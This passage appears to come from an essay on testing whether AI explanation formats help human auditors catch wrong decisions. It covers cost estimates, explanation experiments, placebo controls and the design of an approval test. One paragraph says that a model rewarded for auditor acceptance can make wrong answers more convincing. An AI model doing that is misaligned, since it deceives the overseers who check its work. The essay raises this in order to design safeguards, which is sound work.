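|---|---|
| Accept everything | 100 hours |
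| Reject everything | 95 hours |
| Auditors without explanations | 39.5 hours |
| No mistakes | 0 hours |

Of the auditors' 39.5 hours per 100 decisions, 9.5 come from rejecting right decisions and 30 from accepting wrong ones. If the case file contains enough to spot every error, perfect explanations would save all 39.5 hours, or about 24 minutes per decision. A realistic format would save much less. No format is worth using if auditors need more than about 24 minutes to read and check each explanation.

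The result depends heavily on how much time is lost to each missed error. If it were 2 hours instead of 20, the bank would lose 10 hours per 100 decisions by accepting everything and 12.5 by relying on the auditors' judgements. It would then do better to drop the checks than to look for a better explanation, provided those figures cover all the harm. They may well leave out the harm to applicants the bank wrongly refuses.

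Guo and colleagues applied their method to two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were bad at this without explanations, so they had plenty of room to improve, and explanations raised their accuracy by 8 to 10 percentage points. In the other, people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations added little to the information people already used, and the changes in accuracy ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 1. The method would have predicted this result before the experiment.

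The hotel experiment also had a control group that saw words highlighted at random. This group's accuracy rose by 7 points, almost as much as with the real explanations, and the margins of error overlap. The random highlighting may have encouraged people to read more carefully or to rely more on the AI's prediction. An organisation that compares an explanation format only with a bare answer could mistake a similar effect for an effect of the explanation's content. If it has the resources for a fourth group, it should give that group a placebo, such as an explanation with the same layout but no relevant reasons.

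The third demonstration is closest to an audit. The auditor received a list of the internal features that were most active when a model read a text, and had to decide whether someone had trained that model on toxic comments. In theory, three features contained almost all the useful information, but accuracy kept improving slightly up to five features, when it was 4 points higher than without any. Because the auditor was a language model, Qwen3-14B, this shows how the method could work in an audit but doesn't show how well human auditors would do.

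R_X is hard to estimate. The organisation needs a statistical model of how cases relate to outcomes, and with thousands of words or pixels per case, such a model can memorise the past cases and appear perfect. Guo and colleagues reduce this risk by grouping similar cases and checking the score on cases they had set aside. Auditors may also know things that are not in the file, such as a branch's reputation for careless paperwork, in which case R_X is too low. A rough estimate is still useful when it shows that explanations have almost nothing to add.

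### Objections to the gate

Testing takes skilled people away from their work. In the bank's example, three groups of 25 auditors judge 16 answers each. At three minutes per answer, that takes 60 hours of auditors' time, and finding cases with known answers may well take longer. This would be excessive for a system that sorts office mail, where six paraphrase interviews would be enough. Paying auditors for 60 hours is a small part of the cost of a system that helps to decide thousands of loans or diagnoses. Organisations that use the same format for the same task could share a test, as long as their auditors and model versions are similar.

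Developers may tune a format to pass. A format whose true rate of false acceptance is exactly at the limit should pass a single test only about 5% of the time, but ten attempts with slightly different versions give it about a 40% chance of passing at least once. An independent tester should therefore choose the cases, keep them secret, use new ones for each attempt and report all the attempts. Developers should not use auditors' acceptance as a reward in training, because a model can increase acceptance by making wrong answers more convincing. A format that exposes the kinds of error in the test could still be bad at exposing others. The bank can check for this by including in the next test any errors it discovers after approval.

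A harder problem is that errors are rare in practice. If 2% of a system's answers are wrong, a test with a realistic mix would need 10,000 judgements to include 200 on wrong answers. A test in which half the answers are wrong would need only 400, but it probably makes auditors more suspicious than they are at work. A format that passes when auditors accept 15% of the wrong answers in the test could therefore lead them to accept more in use. A smaller second test, in which only 10% of the answers are wrong, would give some idea of how many more. After approving a format, the organisation could also add known wrong answers to auditors' ordinary work, with a safeguard to stop anyone acting on them. It should tell auditors that it does this, but not when.

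Experts may not need the explanation, because they can check the answer themselves, and few of them may be available. Giving each expert more cases only partly makes up for a small number of experts. If the correlation between one person's judgements is 0.1, those judgements are never worth more than 10 independent ones, however many cases that person judges. A test in which ten radiologists accept 15% of wrong answers therefore cannot show that radiologists in general accept fewer than 20%, even if each judges a thousand scans. But if those ten are the only people who will use the format, the hospital only needs to know how well they do, and it can find that out by giving each of them more cases. The approval should then apply only to those ten, and the hospital should test anyone who joins them.

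Auditors will sometimes do better with the AI's answer alone than with any explanation format. This is plausible when they are good at checking the source material and the explanation distracts them from it. The organisation should then leave the explanation out, or let auditors open it only after recording their own judgement, though it would have to test the second option too. A law may still entitle the person affected by the decision to an explanation, which needs a separate test because it serves a different purpose. A customer who has been refused a phone contract needs to see whether the company used the wrong income or someone else's debts. The test should therefore give customers explanations of decisions with and without such mistakes and count how often they challenge the mistaken ones.
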